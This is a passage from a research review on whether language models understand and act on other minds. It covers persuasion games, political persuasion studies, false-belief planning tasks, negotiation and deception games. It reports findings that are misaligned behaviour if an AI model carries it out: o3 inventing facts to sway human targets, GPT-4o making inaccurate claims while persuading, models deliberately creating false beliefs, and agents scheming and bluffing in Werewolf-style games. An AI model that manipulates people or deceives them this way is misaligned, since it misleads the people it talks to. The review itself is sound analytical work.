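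Models show much the same weakness on problems that don't involve other minds. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 on problems with missing information. For example, a model is told that an animal can swim and has to decide whether it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It may need to ask up to three questions, about gills, eggs and feathers. The models generally detected that something was missing but underestimated how much, and often stopped asking too soon. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it.

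When Huang and colleagues supplied all the missing facts, the models solved the logic problems. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only slightly, so misjudging the number was not their only problem. In MindGames, too, reasoning models do well once they have the information but often fail to collect it.

Training may be part of the cause. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that more than half lacked important information, such as the budget in a request for a laptop recommendation. The seven models they tested asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11 per cent of such cases, and larger models were not clearly better. Zhang and colleagues blame training that mostly rewards direct answers to single messages. A model they trained to ask did so for more than 88 per cent of vague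 requests, without asking unnecessary questions about complete ones.

Newer models also differ in how much clarification they ask for. *LHAW* (2026) tested models on long tasks with incomplete instructions. Among runs in which the model asked the user something, GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38 per cent, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31 per cent. Asking too little looks more like a habit that depends on how each company trains its models than a basic inability to understand other people. If it came from such an inability, it would be surprising for one leading model to have the opposite problem.

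A habit of answering directly could explain why o1-preview started by trying to persuade the target, and why a form that listed questions as possible moves helped so much. It doesn't fully explain o3's losses, because o3 asked plenty of questions and still chose its facts badly. The successful variants don't disprove Moore and colleagues' account either. The form divided the problem into what the target knows, values and prefers, which is much of the causal model they think language models lack, and the example game showed how to use such a causal model.

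There is also some evidence that models have at least some causal understanding of beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of Slater and colleagues' tasks, which involve changing beliefs through actions alone. Moore and colleagues say that o3's failure could also reflect limits on planning over several steps, on working memory, or on keeping track of what it knows.

The game about the screening system comes closest to showing whether models struggle with minds in particular or with asking questions in general. The persuader must ask the same questions and do the same calculation, but isn't dealing with a person. DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary models did no better than in the standard hidden game, which suggests that their difficulty wasn't specific to minds. But with only 20 games per model, Moore and colleagues could easily have missed a modest improvement, and they didn't report this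 version for o3. If o3 asked the screening system the necessary questions and then won, that would suggest a particular problem with minds, whereas another opening sales pitch would point to a more general one.

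## Why can a model persuade people when it fails against a rational target?

In 2026, Moore and colleagues ran MindGames twice more, with people as targets instead of a program. o3 won about half of its hidden games against people, compared with only 6 per cent against the program.

### People as targets

In Experiment 2, the targets role-played assigned values, such as liking safety, disliking development speed and not caring about public trust. They also saw the usual incomplete list of facts, and earned a dollar for choosing the best proposal according to their assigned values. Human persuaders earned a dollar for each success. Nobody knew until afterwards whether they were talking to a person or to o3.

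In Experiment 3, the targets used their own values. They first said in a survey whether they wanted each attribute to increase, decrease or stay the same, and the researchers converted the answers into likes, dislikes and indifference. A persuader could now also win by changing what the target cared about.

The table shows the percentage of games each persuader won, with the number of games in brackets.

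| Persuader | Target's values | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Assigned | 34 (44) | 35 (62) |
| o3 | Assigned | 51 (43) | 66 (35) |
| People | Their own | 37 (57) | 54 (48) |
| o3 | Their own | 43 (23) | 94 (18) |

In the hidden version, both o3 and human persuaders did far better than the 7.5 per cent that random disclosure could achieve. o3's lead over human persuaders was significant in the revealed version of Experiments 2 and 3 (p = 0.005 and p = 0.013), but its smaller leads in the hidden version could be due to chance. Seeing the target's mental states made no significant difference to human persuaders in either experiment, or to o3 in Experiment 2. In Experiment 3 it helped o3 significantly (p = 0.005), and more than it helped human persuaders (p = 0.043).

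The samples are small. Before looking at the data, Moore and colleagues halved their planned 200 games per condition because too many participants were dropping out. They kept only 184 of 413 games in Experiment 2 and 146 of 422 in Experiment 3. In most of the games they excluded, the target's first choice, before any messages, didn't fit the target's values. Others were never finished.

This rule makes sense because a target who already preferred the persuader's proposal would otherwise count as a success without any persuasion. But in Experiment 3 it removed 75 per cent of o3's finished games and 49 per cent of the human persuaders' games. The persuaders can't have caused this difference, because the targets made their first choice before the conversation, but the targets left in the two groups may not be comparable. o3's 94 per cent success rate comes from 17 wins in 18 games. Even if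 those games were independent, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 99 per cent.

With the mismatched games put back in, two findings from Experiment 3 are no longer significant: that o3 did better when it could see the target's mental states, and that it gained more from this than people did. Correcting for seven hypothesis tests also makes the second finding non-significant, and moves o3's lead over people in the revealed version to p = 0.051. But with the mismatched games included, o3 beat human persuaders in the hidden version as well. o3 therefore seems to have been at least as persuasive as these human persuaders, but it is unclear how much it gained from knowing the target's values.

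### Replaying the messages

To find out why people were easier to persuade, Moore and colleagues worked out what the rational target would have chosen given the same facts. The table shows the results for Experiment 2 as percentages.

| Persuader and version | Persuaded the person | Would have persuaded the program |
|---|---|---|
| People, hidden | 34 | 2 |
| o3, hidden | 51 | 2 |
| People, revealed | 35 | 0 |
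| o3, revealed | 66 | 17 |

In Experiment 3, with both versions combined, human persuaders won 45 per cent of games against human targets but would have won only 4 per cent against the program. For o3, the figures were 66 per cent and 12 per cent. So most people who changed their minds had not received the facts that would have changed the program's choice.

GPT-4o also labelled the messages in these experiments, so missed disclosures may have made the replay figures too low. But at the error rate found when people checked its labels, GPT-4o would catch both necessary facts more than half the time, so missed disclosures can't explain the difference between 2 and 51 per cent.

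The replay doesn't measure what a persuader can do. People won 29 per cent of hidden games when they played against the program, but only 2 per cent in the replay. A persuader whose target agrees after one fact has no reason to look for the second. The evidence that o3 can't plan around hidden mental states therefore still comes from the original experiment.

### Ties and shared interests

The researchers also compared each person's final choice in Experiment 2 with the program's. The two matched in 61 per cent of games. In another 20 per cent, the person and the program chose different proposals that were equally good according to the disclosed facts. In the remaining 19 per cent, the person's choice was better once all nine facts were counted, and the program's choice was not better in any game.

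Across the four groups, persuaders won about 45 per cent of games and would have won about 4 per cent against the program. The games in which person and program disagreed account for almost all of this gap, and about half of those games were ties.

In a tie, the program keeps its first preference, but a person may choose what the persuader wants, since they appear to lose nothing by it. This makes the game much easier. In the example game from the previous section, either of the two useful facts is enough to tie A with C. A persuader who discloses two random facts in that game beats the program 2.5 per cent of the time, and one who discloses four beats it 6.6 per cent. If the target settled every tie in the persuader's favour, those rates would rise to 35 and 45 per cent. Human persuaders in the hidden version of Experiment 2 disclosed about two facts and won 34 per cent of games, while o3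 disclosed about four and won 51 per cent. These results are close to 35 and 45 per cent partly by coincidence, because other games have different facts and ties explain only about half of the gap. Still, a persuader could do well with badly chosen facts against a target who settles ties this way.

The other half of the gap comes from games in which the persuader and target shared an interest. In the example game, A is better for the target than C once all nine facts are known, so moving to A is good for both sides even if the target never hears the facts that justify it. Moore and colleagues say some of the games were like this.

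They also conclude that o3's success was not due to human error, because people almost never ended up with a worse choice than the program's. That conclusion is too strong. The program always picks the option that scores highest on the disclosed facts, so anyone who chose differently, except in a tie, picked an option that scored lower on those facts. These people may have reasonably trusted a persuader who seemed to know more than they did. Or they may have given in to pressure and been lucky that the games were built so that giving in led to a good choice.

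### Targets who volunteer what they want

People also tell a persuader things without being asked. In a hidden game about school lunches, o3 wanted the target to choose B. The target preferred A and volunteered that it was good for animal welfare and kept students' choice of meals high. o3 replied that B was just as good for animals, and that too much choice leads children to pick less healthy food and waste more of it. The target began to waver and eventually chose B.

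When the targets were people, o3 hardly needed to ask questions, which was the step it was bad at. It made 0.4 appeals per hidden game in Experiment 2 and 0.6 in Experiment 3, compared with 4.7 against the program, yet people revealed at least as much of what they knew. However, o3 does not seem to have used what people volunteered to choose its facts well, because those facts rarely persuaded the program in the replay.

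The lunch game suggests that o3 was instead trying to change the target's values. The target valued choice, so o3 argued that choice was less valuable than it seemed. This wouldn't have affected the program, because its values are fixed. o3 also added details that weren't in the game, such as the claim that children with too many options throw away up to a fifth of their food. In a game about ocean energy, it added slow turbines, artificial reefs and a share of revenue for restoring kelp and coral.

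### Does the number of facts matter?

o3 gave its human targets many more facts than human persuaders did: 4.4 against 1.9 per hidden game in Experiment 2, and 5.1 against 2.6 in Experiment 3. It also wrote more than twice as many words per message. Moore and colleagues suggest that people tolerated this flood of information and may even have found it persuasive, whereas the program could penalise a badly chosen fact.

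The paper's own data give little sign that saying more was persuasive. The number of different facts a persuader disclosed didn't predict success in either experiment after controlling for who the persuader was, and in Experiment 2 longer messages were associated with less success. But the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 people in the UK to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, in most cases with a language model that argued for one side. Some models received the person's initial rating and the reasons they gave for it. In other conditions, the researchers used this information and details like age and party to train the models or select their replies. On average, personalisation increased the shift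 in opinion by only 0.43 points, and no method increased it by more than one point.

The instructions made a bigger difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Models told to draw out the person's views before arguing, which is how a persuader should play a hidden game of MindGames, did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

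The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But telling another model to make facts up didn't make it more persuasive.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the role of volume in persuasion. It compared models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, but they also wrote 294 words per message to the debaters' 54 and replied in under a second. When the researchers made a model roughly match the debaters' message length and response time, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had been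 coached to compete with it.

This shows that the models' advantage depends on how much they can write. The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the advantage may not come from the claims. The other evidence is a correlation across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, in which the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness.

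Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found a less consistent pattern in two experiments with 19,145 people. The same instruction to concentrate on facts did not make models more persuasive overall. In the second experiment, it cut GPT-5's effect on the share of people taking its side from 20 to 11 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose slightly, from 17 to 20. In 4,790 conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers was not clearly linked to how far opinions moved. Opinion change was most strongly linked to models urging people to act, for example by contacting their representative, though models may do this mostly with people who already agree.

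In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested how important facts are by forbidding models to use them. Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban may make a model worse at arguing in general. More information probably helps many models persuade, but it doesn't help all of them.

### Is knowing the listener useful?

Other studies disagree about personalisation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people in an invented scenario, found that people tended to side with an AI assistant over an expert even when the assistant's arguments weren't tailored to them.

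The best-known result on the other side comes from Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Its main finding, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), was that GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading them than a human debater without that information. Because both the persuader and the information differ, the comparison can't show how much the information contributed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) calls the evidence on personalised AI persuasion mixed, but notes that tailoring had an advantage across 57 studies of printed health materials.

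These findings support Moore and colleagues' warning that success at persuasion is not evidence of advanced theory of mind. They also suggest that persuasion in real life may not need much planning theory of mind, but the evidence for that is weaker because none of these experiments removed the model's knowledge of its listener. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models without personal information could still read everything the person wrote during the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a model gains from knowing about someone in advance. That gain could be small because people soon explain themselves.

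The same study found that conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Part of that advantage may come from answering the person's objections. But a conversation also has room for more facts and holds people's attention for longer, so the comparison doesn't show how much tailoring contributes.

Making many claims can also make up for not knowing the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims are more persuasive: each claim may add a little, a long list may look like a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a given listener is open to. If the third reason is right, a persuader doesn't need to find out which argument will work on which listener, as long as the other arguments do no harm.

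In MindGames, some facts can hurt the persuader's case by making a third proposal look best, and which facts do this depends on what the target values. Political conversations rarely work this way, because a model arguing for one policy can usually leave out the facts against it without knowing anything about the listener.

Moore and colleagues also suggest that people often judge messages by superficial cues, and that human persuaders may have the advantage with listeners who think harder. Nobody has tested this directly, but how long AI persuasion lasts is some indirect evidence, because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The models' effect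 had therefore lasted at least as well as the humans'.

Researchers could test how much a persuader needs to understand its listener by giving some people messages that a model had written for someone else with the same initial opinion. These people would receive as many facts as the original recipients, but the messages would not respond to what they had said. If they changed their minds as often as the original recipients, tailoring would have contributed little.

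## Does the failure persist in newer models and in tasks without conversation?

In the hidden version of the persuasion game, o3 won only 6 per cent of its games against the rational target. It appears to be the newest model with published results on that game, but it came out in April 2025, and nobody knows yet whether the much more capable models released since then would do better. Researchers have tested newer models on other tasks that involve planning around what someone else believes. The most similar task, from Slater and colleagues, requires a model to change someone else's beliefs without conversation.

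### Changing a belief by moving a laptop

The model receives a list of statements and has to make them all true at once. Some describe where people and objects are, and others describe what people believe. The model can send people in and out of rooms, move objects between rooms, put them in containers, and change properties such as a laptop's charge. The characters always go where the model sends them and do nothing on their own.

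Fixed rules determine what the characters believe, and the characters never guess. They see everything that happens in the room they are in and nothing that happens elsewhere. When they enter a room, they see its current state, except for what is inside containers.

In one example, everyone and everything starts in the same room. Olivia must end up in the cafeteria and the laptop in the reception, but she must believe that the laptop is in the break room.

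| Step | Where the laptop is | Where Olivia thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room | Break room | Break room |
| Send Olivia to the cafeteria | Break room | Break room |
| Move the laptop to the reception | Reception | Break room |

The order matters, because if the laptop left the break room before Olivia did, she would see it go.

Other goals are second order. Suppose the goal is for Liam to wrongly believe that Olivia thinks the laptop is in the break room, when she knows it is in the reception. The model could take both of them to the break room with the laptop, send Liam away, move the laptop to the reception and then bring Olivia there to see it. Liam last saw Olivia with the laptop in the break room, so he has no reason to change his mind about what she thinks.

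Slater and colleagues wrote 24 basic goals and combined some of them in twos and threes, which gave 120 goals. They set each goal in five places, including a hospital, a military base and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks. Every belief in the goal is true in 160 tasks, and the other 440 require at least one false belief. Each task also has a question version, in which the model reads a story where the goal comes about and answers a question about each statement. The model passes only if every answer is right.

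Six models attempted all the tasks, and 40 people recruited online attempted 15 each. The table shows the percentage they passed. The true-belief figures follow from the variances and differences the paper reports.

| Model | Planning, true beliefs | Planning, false beliefs | Questions, false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| People | 89.4 | 54.8 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
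| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

GPT-5 completed 82 per cent of the planning tasks and people completed 64 per cent. No other model beat people, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the six. GPT-5's lead comes entirely from the false-belief tasks. People worked with a picture of the rooms and dragged things around in it, because participants in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with text alone. A text version would probably have made GPT-5's lead larger.

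### Planning without a gap

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much better at answering questions about false beliefs than at creating them, the familiar gap between recognising a belief and using it. GPT-5 had no such gap, and it completed 74 of the 102 false-belief tasks whose question versions it had failed. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in that format. The planning version may also be easier in one respect, because a planner can choose a short, simple series of events, while a reader has to follow the story it is given.

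GPT-5 did show a gap when the goals got longer. On 240 extra tasks that combined four or five basic goals, it passed 58 per cent of the planning versions and 69 per cent of the question versions.

People and all six models did better when the beliefs in the goal were true. Slater and colleagues see this as a good sign, since an agent that wanted to deceive people would need to create false beliefs, which it could do without lying, for instance by choosing which documents journalists see. But a true-belief goal requires little. The two Haiku models completed more than 85 per cent of those tasks, yet only one false-belief task between them in 880 attempts. A model that ignores beliefs and puts everything where the goal says it should be will often succeed, because the characters are watching. Creating a false belief is harder, whatever the model's intentions, because it means keeping someone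 from seeing something. The difference between true-belief and false-belief tasks was also only 8 points for GPT-5, compared with 35 for people, so this good sign may disappear as models improve.

GPT-5's success rate varied more between the five settings than people's did, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 1 for people. Slater and colleagues think models may rely more on associations between words, while people seem to use one general ability. The evidence for this is thin because, with 120 tasks in each setting, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3 or 4 points for GPT-5 and about 4 for people if the tasks were independent. People's consistency was therefore probably partly luck.

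The study also can't show how much written reasoning helped, because Slater and colleagues didn't run any model with reasoning turned off. They allowed up to 4,096 reasoning tokens before each step.

### What hidden persuasion adds

GPT-5's success and o3's failure come from tasks that differ in several ways.

| | Moving people and objects | Hidden persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| What the model knows at the start | The whole situation | The facts about each proposal |
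| What it must find out | Nothing | What the target knows and values |
| How the other party behaves | Goes where the model sends them | Chooses according to its own values |
| Feedback | The rules determine the effect of each move | Truthful answers, but only to questions |
| Shortest plan | Three steps in Olivia's case, more for larger goals | Two messages |
| Undoing a mistake | Often possible, by letting the person look again | Impossible, because the target never forgets a fact |

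The length of the plan can't explain o3's failure, since two messages are enough. The target's values and perfect memory make persuasion harder, but they are also part of the revealed version, where o3 won most of its games. The missing information is therefore the most likely cause. Slater and colleagues similarly guess that failures in real-world tasks will come from other demands, such as metacognition, which includes knowing what one doesn't know.

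However, GPT-5 is also newer than o3, and neither model seems to have published results on the other's task. GPT-5 might win at o3's task by asking the target the right questions. A small change to the laptop task would help settle this. Some characters could go in and out of the rooms before the model takes over, so that it has to ask them what they saw before it can plan. If a model did well in the original task and badly in this one, the missing information would be the cause.

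### Negotiators who know what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) used negotiations over a car to test whether models do well once they have the missing information. Qwen3-235B, an open reasoning model from 2025, played both buyer and seller. The two had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and some terms mattered more to each side than others. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

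The table shows each side's average score in 100 negotiations of each kind. A score of 0 means the deal was no better than walking away, and 1 means it was ideal.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's preferences, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but the results show no sign of the gain a good negotiator would get from this information.

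The models had picked up the information in the list. In one reasoning trace, the buyer correctly named the seller's most important terms before anyone had made an offer. But sellers tended to use the information to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for much in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way. The price also depended far more on the first figure either side mentioned than on how much they cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues found the same overall pattern with DeepSeek-R1, and making the models write out each proposed trade first didn't lead to better deals.

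Knowing what the other party wanted didn't help these negotiators the way it helped o3. One reason could be that the persuasion target follows a simple rule, so a persuader can work out a winning message in advance, whereas a negotiator has to plan for someone who makes counter-offers. The sellers may also have been too obliging, as chatbots often are, though the buyers were not. Neither model is close to today's best, and a newer one might bargain harder.

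### When information arrives without asking

In the card game Hanabi, players work as a team and can see everyone's cards except their own. They score a point for each card they play in the right order, up to 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Giving a good hint is a kind of intervention planning. Players also have to work out their own cards from teammates' hints, but they don't have to ask for those hints.

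Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 models play in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally scored above 13, while ordinary models scored below 10. The best models averaged between 15 and 18, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players. As in most such studies, the reasoning and ordinary models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them.

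The researchers also tried a longer prompt that gave advice on strategy and listed what each card could still be. It raised the scores of nearly all the reasoning models, by an average of 2.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini. All but one of the ordinary models did worse with it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about four points. As in the 2025 persuasion experiments, long reasoning seems to help models use information once they have it.

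Reasoning doesn't help models in every game that involves giving hints. In Decrypto, players give clues that a teammate should understand but an eavesdropping opponent should not. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) adapts two classic psychology experiments to this game, and reasoning models did significantly worse on them than older models.

Poker involves hidden information but no conversation. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a poker tournament between ten leading models of February 2026, with 20,000 hands for each pair. After every hand, both players saw each other's cards, and they kept a full record for up to 100 hands, so they could study an opponent's habits. GPT-5.2 won by far the most, gaining 46.6 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2.

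These results don't show how well the models understood their opponents. Their instructions were to start from a strategy that is hard for any opponent to beat, and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's tendencies. A model could win a lot of money just by following the first part. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites another poker study, in which agents began to model their opponents over repeated hands, but only if they had persistent memory. That makes it more plausible that o3 did worse in the persuasion game because it lost its earlier reasoning at every turn.

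### Finding out who is lying

In Werewolf and Mafia, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and know who their teammates are. The other players have to work out who they are from what everyone says, and vote them out. Players can ask questions, but the people they ask may lie, unlike the persuasion target.

Mafia was one of four games in the MindGames Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 that is unrelated to Moore and colleagues' game of the same name. The others were the word game Codenames and versions of two standard games from game theory, Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the organisers' account of the results, reports that 76 teams entered 944 agents. GPT-5 is among the newest models they used.

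The Mafia rankings are very weak evidence about social reasoning. In the division for small models, the winning agent made an illegal move or some other error in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents did so in 129, and an opponent's error ended 61 of those games. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, so players had hardly any time to deceive or catch anyone. The organisers conclude that an agent could rank highly mostly by surviving other agents' mistakes. Agents made far fewer errors in Colonel Blotto, but players never talk in that game.

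The results for different roles are more informative. One team's agents won between 88 and 96 per cent of games as mafia, but only 16 per cent as villagers until the team redesigned them. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) describes the same imbalance in Werewolf, whichever model or prompt the researchers used. The gap resembles the one between the revealed and hidden persuasion games, since the mafia know from the start what the villagers have to find out. But the rules may also favour the mafia. *CaM-Wolf* acknowledges that informed players have a natural advantage but attributes most of the gap to the models. Testing that explanation would require results from people playing the same roles under the same rules.

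Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues dealt with the imbalance by estimating how much each model helped its team in each role, compared with the other models. The ten models that played poker also played over 31,000 games of Werewolf. Gemini 3 Pro came first and helped its team both as a werewolf and as a villager, so it did well even without inside information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurt its team when it played the seer, who secretly learns other players' roles and must share this without attracting suspicion.

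Gemini 3 Pro lost money at poker, so a model's results in one game with hidden information are a poor guide to its results in another. Because these ratings compare models only with each other, even the best model could be weak by human standards. In another Werewolf test, which *Confident at the moment of action* cites, models were only about 52 per cent accurate at judging whether other players were being deceptive.

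More recent models seem to be better at this. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. The evil players schemed together in secret and bluffed creatively, and the good players sometimes exposed them by pooling what they knew. Patel also saw limits in how well the models planned over a long game.

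Training greatly improves play in games like these. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on three such games, and its win rate against a much stronger model rose from 33 to 81 per cent. Better prompts added only about six points. Some of the poor play in other studies may therefore come from a lack of relevant training, which more reasoning during play wouldn't make up for.

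## Can training or added planning steps make models act on what others believe?

Besides training models on whole games, researchers have worked on how models use an estimate of what the other party thinks to choose what to say or do next. Some have the model write that estimate before each move, as the belief-writing methods do before answering a question about a story. Others train the model to make better estimates or to use them better. Nearly all of these researchers test their systems with language models or simple programs as the other party, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold with people.

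### An estimate before each move

*Enhancing Common Ground Alignment and Negotiation through Theory of Mind Modeling* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MindDial, an early system. One of its tests is a game in which two players have private lists of friends, with details such as hobbies and employers, and must talk to find the one friend on both lists. Before each reply, the model predicts who the shared friend is and who its partner thinks the shared friend is. Both predictions then go into the prompt for the reply, with an instruction to resolve any difference between them. MindDial writes one reply each time and doesn't simulate or score alternatives.

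In the main test, two copies of a model played each other. The table shows the percentage of games in which they found the friend, depending on which estimates they had.

| Model | No estimates | Own view | Partner's view | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.7 | 28.3 | 29.3 | 28.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 36.3 | 42.0 | 39.3 | 44.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 69.7 | 76.0 |

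GPT-3.5 more than doubled its success rate when it wrote both its own view and its partner's, but GPT-4 barely improved, and it did worse when it wrote only its partner's view. Three of the four models did better when they wrote their own view than when they wrote their partner's. A model's own view of who the friend is has little to do with theory of mind, since it is just the model's current answer to the puzzle. So much of the gain may come from keeping notes on the problem. Qiu and colleagues didn't compare MindDial with plain chain of thought, which would have let the models keep such notes in their own way.

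The Llama models were also trained to imitate the next line in human conversations, first without estimates and then, on a small sample, with them. When these models used their own estimates during play, they did worse than with none. The improvements in the table therefore presumably depended on estimates from a stronger model, which had already solved part of the puzzle by naming the likely friend.

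MindDial never checks an estimate against what the partner does next. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) added such a check and tested it in several games, including a version of rock, paper, scissors. Riemer and colleagues saw Llama 2 predict moves in rock, paper, scissors without exploiting them.

In Hypothetical Minds, GPT-4 watches the opponent and writes hypotheses about its strategy, such as that it always plays rock. It uses each of the best hypotheses to predict the opponent's next move, and after the round the program updates the value V of each one:

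V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The system accepts a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at zero reaches 0.7 after four correct predictions in a row (0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76), and one mistake then lowers V to 0.23. GPT-4 plans its own play around the accepted hypothesis. The model's weights don't change, so the only learning signal is whether its predictions come true.

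The opponents were programmed bots, some with a fixed strategy and some that adapted. Hypothetical Minds beat every comparison system in all nine rock, paper, scissors scenarios. One of those systems, PlanReAct, writes a plan before acting and shares the other components, but it doesn't write or test hypotheses. The comparison with PlanReAct is the closest Cross and colleagues come to a comparison with plain chain of thought. In a further test, scores improved when they added the check on predictions to a version that only wrote hypotheses.

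Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. The system calls GPT-4 eight times per planning step while it is looking for a good hypothesis and only twice once it has one, yet it plays much better after finding one. Episodes that cost more than $10 tended to go worse, because most of them involved a long search. But an opponent that plays many rounds with a simple strategy reveals more about itself than Karl does in a single conversation about trains.

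### Learning from simulated conversations

A planner can also predict the effects of a remark before making it. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, used this kind of lookahead to produce training data for a system called ToMA. In one scenario, two friends camping in the cold have a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share.

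The model reads the start of the conversation and writes two guesses about what each friend believes, wants or feels. For each guess it writes two replies, which gives four candidates. The program plays out each candidate for up to four more turns, with a larger model as the partner. Another model then scores each friend from 0 to 10 on how fully they achieved their goal, and the program averages the two scores. It keeps every candidate that scores at least 9, or the best one if none does, and trains the model to write the successful guesses and replies. After training, the model writes one guess and one reply per turn, without simulating later turns.

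The table shows average goal scores in 450 conversations. The third and fourth columns are for models trained on only half of the selected material.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, writes mental states | Trained on replies | Trained on mental states | ToMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.25 | 5.93 | 6.60 | 6.69 | 6.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.26 | 7.30 | 7.43 | 7.46 | 7.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.11 | 6.67 | 6.88 | 6.46 | 7.48 |

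The models trained only on replies never wrote down a mental state, but they achieved 41 to 85 per cent of ToMA's gain. On 14 harder scenarios, they achieved 29 to 43 per cent. Lookahead alone therefore produces a good deal of the gain, and writing mental states seems to add more when the situation is difficult. The two effects can't be fully separated, because the selected replies were first written in response to guesses about mental states. The study also didn't test a model that wrote an ordinary chain of thought, so some of the remaining gain could come from any kind of written preparation.

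The scores also partly measure cooperation. Both friends were copies of the same model, and each score is the average for the two sides. ToMA compromised and offered solutions more than the untrained model did, which helps when both sides do it. Hwang and colleagues also paired ToMA with untrained partners of four sizes in the harder scenarios and scored only how well it met its own goals. With two of the partners, the 3-billion-parameter version did better than an untrained model that wrote mental states, and with the other two it did worse. The 7-billion version did better with three partners and equally well with the fourth.

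ToMA held up better than the untrained model in long conversations. As the turn limit rose from 5 to 20, ToMA's goal score rose while the untrained model's fell, apparently because that model kept repeating the same argument.

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained small models for persuasion, where the two sides' interests conflict more. Before each message, the persuader lists three objections that the other side might have. A separate classifier reads the conversation and predicts how strongly the other side agrees with each objection. The persuader sees these predictions, reasons in writing and sends its message without first comparing several options.

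During training, the other side is Qwen2.5-7B, which a prompt has told to start out opposed to the claim. After replying, it rates its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim, because language models sometimes agree with both. The program combines the two ratings into a score between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then rewards the persuader for raising it:

reward = rise in agreement / largest rise still possible

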